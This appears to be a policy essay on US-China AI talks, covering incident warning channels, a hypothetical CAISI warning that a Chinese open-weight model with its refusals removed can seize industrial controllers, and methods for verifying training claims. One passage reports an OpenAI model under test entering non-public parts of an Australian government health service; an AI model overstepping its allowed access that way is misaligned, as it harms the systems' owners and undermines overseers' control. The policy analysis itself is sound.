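MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls, Chinese access to American models and limits on open-weight releases off the agenda. They expect Beijing to see any pressure on open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. But leaving open models out entirely would be a mistake, because the most useful thing a Chinese developer could give foreign defenders is notice before it publishes the weights. Washington could ask for a week's notice without asking anyone to cancel a release. MacCarthy has separately proposed banning unsafe open models from the American market and using the ban as leverage with Beijing, and that proposal would be difficult to keep out of the talks.

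Others want more from the talks. The industry analyst Paul Triolo would like the governments to define red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled hacking and model theft. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some limits on Chinese development and modest limits on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think such agreements need trust that the two governments don't yet have.

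### Who would answer the call

A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who understands it and can act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies at least nine Chinese bodies with a stake in the subject, including the internet regulator, the industry, science and foreign ministries, the security services, the army and the China AI Safety and Development Association. None has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The Asia Society expects the two countries to build several connected channels over one or two years, with expert bodies exchanging technical findings under the supervision of diplomats and security officials.

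American responsibilities are also divided among several agencies. Bessent's Treasury leads the talks, CAISI tests the models, and the NSA decides which ones are dangerous enough for the August framework. CAISI's natural counterpart might be Shanghai AI Lab, which runs comparable tests but has no authority over Chinese companies. CAICT has closer ties to the government, but it usually omits model names from its published results. Pairing CAISI with both would cover more than pairing it with only one.

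The governments have not announced who will staff the incident channel, what counts as an incident or what the recipient should do. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. In June an OpenAI model under test entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, investigators in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers and might well have suspected a state operation.

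### A warning without secrets

Suppose CAISI finds that a Chinese open-weight model can take control of a common type of industrial controller, the small computer that runs pumps and switches in power plants. The figures here are invented, but the message could look like this:

| Subject | What Washington tells Beijing | What it keeps back |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and a digital fingerprint of the weights | Other models it tested |
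| Ability | Took control in 6 of 20 attempts, without human help | Prompts and attack code |
| Conditions | Someone had removed the refusals; each attempt cost about $40 | How to remove them |
| Confidence | A second institute got a similar result | The classified benchmark |
| Defence | The manufacturer's update stops the attack | Which American plants have not installed it |

Chinese testers could download the same version, check it against the fingerprint and try to reproduce the result with their own methods, so they would not have to trust CAISI. Power companies in both countries could install the update, and the developer could train its next model differently. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of this kind, in which neither side gives away sensitive technical details.

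A warning from Beijing to Washington about a closed American model would be harder to write, because it would expose the forbidden accounts Chinese testers used. The governments could agree that a developer may close such accounts but not punish the people who reported the flaw. The developer could then look up the tests in its own logs and repeat them.

If CAISI found the same ability in an unreleased American model, it could send only the last part of the message, on defence. Beijing could still infer something from that about how far American models had advanced. If American intelligence officers were themselves using the flaw in the controller, they would probably oppose sending anything. Rewording the message would not solve that problem, so the channel will work best for flaws that neither government wants to exploit.

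### The sceptics

Some critics expect the talks to do harm. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety and recommends a narrow dialogue alongside maximum pressure through export controls. A broad dialogue could let Chinese officials demand chips, teach them American testing methods and reassure the public that the problem was under control.

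These are good reasons to keep the agenda narrow and technical. The case for maximum pressure is less convincing. Chinese commentators say that more curbs only drive their companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). They have an interest in saying so, but Bessent also reported that China had ordered few of the advanced Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy while it tries to build its own. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, so pressure may still slow Chinese developers, but it is much less clear that pressure would make them test their models more carefully.

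### Checking each other's claims

Verification means checking that the other side is doing what it promised. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum in November, argue that governments must first turn broad goals into concrete claims that can be checked. "We develop AI responsibly" is too vague. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the group amodo, gives the better example of a claim that the model running on a particular set of computers has passed certain tests. An inspector who could check that claim could also tell whether a laboratory was observing Amodei's proposed wait. Amodo builds verification tools, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic.

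Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese and Western researchers, divide the methods into three families:

- **Oversight-based.** People do the checking, for instance by inspecting records or interviewing staff.
- **Proof-based.** The developer provides technical evidence that others can check, ideally without seeing the secrets behind it.
- **Infrastructure-based.** The evidence comes from the chips and data centres.

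An earlier proposal, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), combines six approaches so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. They include security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and protection for whistleblowers.

A technical proof might, for example, test Moonshot's claim that it removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. The company could store the training data, the code and regular snapshots of the model, and publish a digital fingerprint of the files so that nobody could alter them later unnoticed. An inspector would then choose some stretches of the training at random, repeat each one from its starting snapshot and check that the result matched the next snapshot. The inspector would also search the data used in those stretches for hacking material.

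If a fraction *f* of the stretches contained forbidden material, the chance that *n* random checks would catch at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If Moonshot had left hacking exercises in 1 percent of the stretches of training, 300 checks would find an affected stretch about 95 percent of the time. If the training had 100,000 stretches, the inspector would have to repeat only 0.3 percent of it. But if the exercises were in 0.1 percent of the stretches, the same 300 checks would find one only 26 percent of the time. Repeating a stretch exactly is also difficult, because small differences between chips change the results slightly.

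An inspector would see the data and code that competitors most want to copy, so *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats the trade-off between transparency and security as a central difficulty. It also discusses the difficulty of proving that something did not happen. Even if Moonshot proved how it trained one model, it could hardly prove that it had not trained another elsewhere.

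The usual precedent is nuclear arms control, in which states learned to inspect each other despite deep distrust. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking large AI projects need be no harder than the arms control problems that states managed. The argument relies on frontier training needing thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than software. It is of little help with models after release, since a criminal can misuse a downloaded model with far fewer chips. American chip controls may also make chips harder to count if they push Chinese laboratories towards smuggled ones, which the laboratories would not want to declare.

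Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some methods are much less mature than others and recommend joint research on tools that both countries could trust. An open-weight model would be a good first subject because its developer has already released the weights and would risk fewer secrets. Anyone could also confirm that the inspectors had examined the model people actually use.
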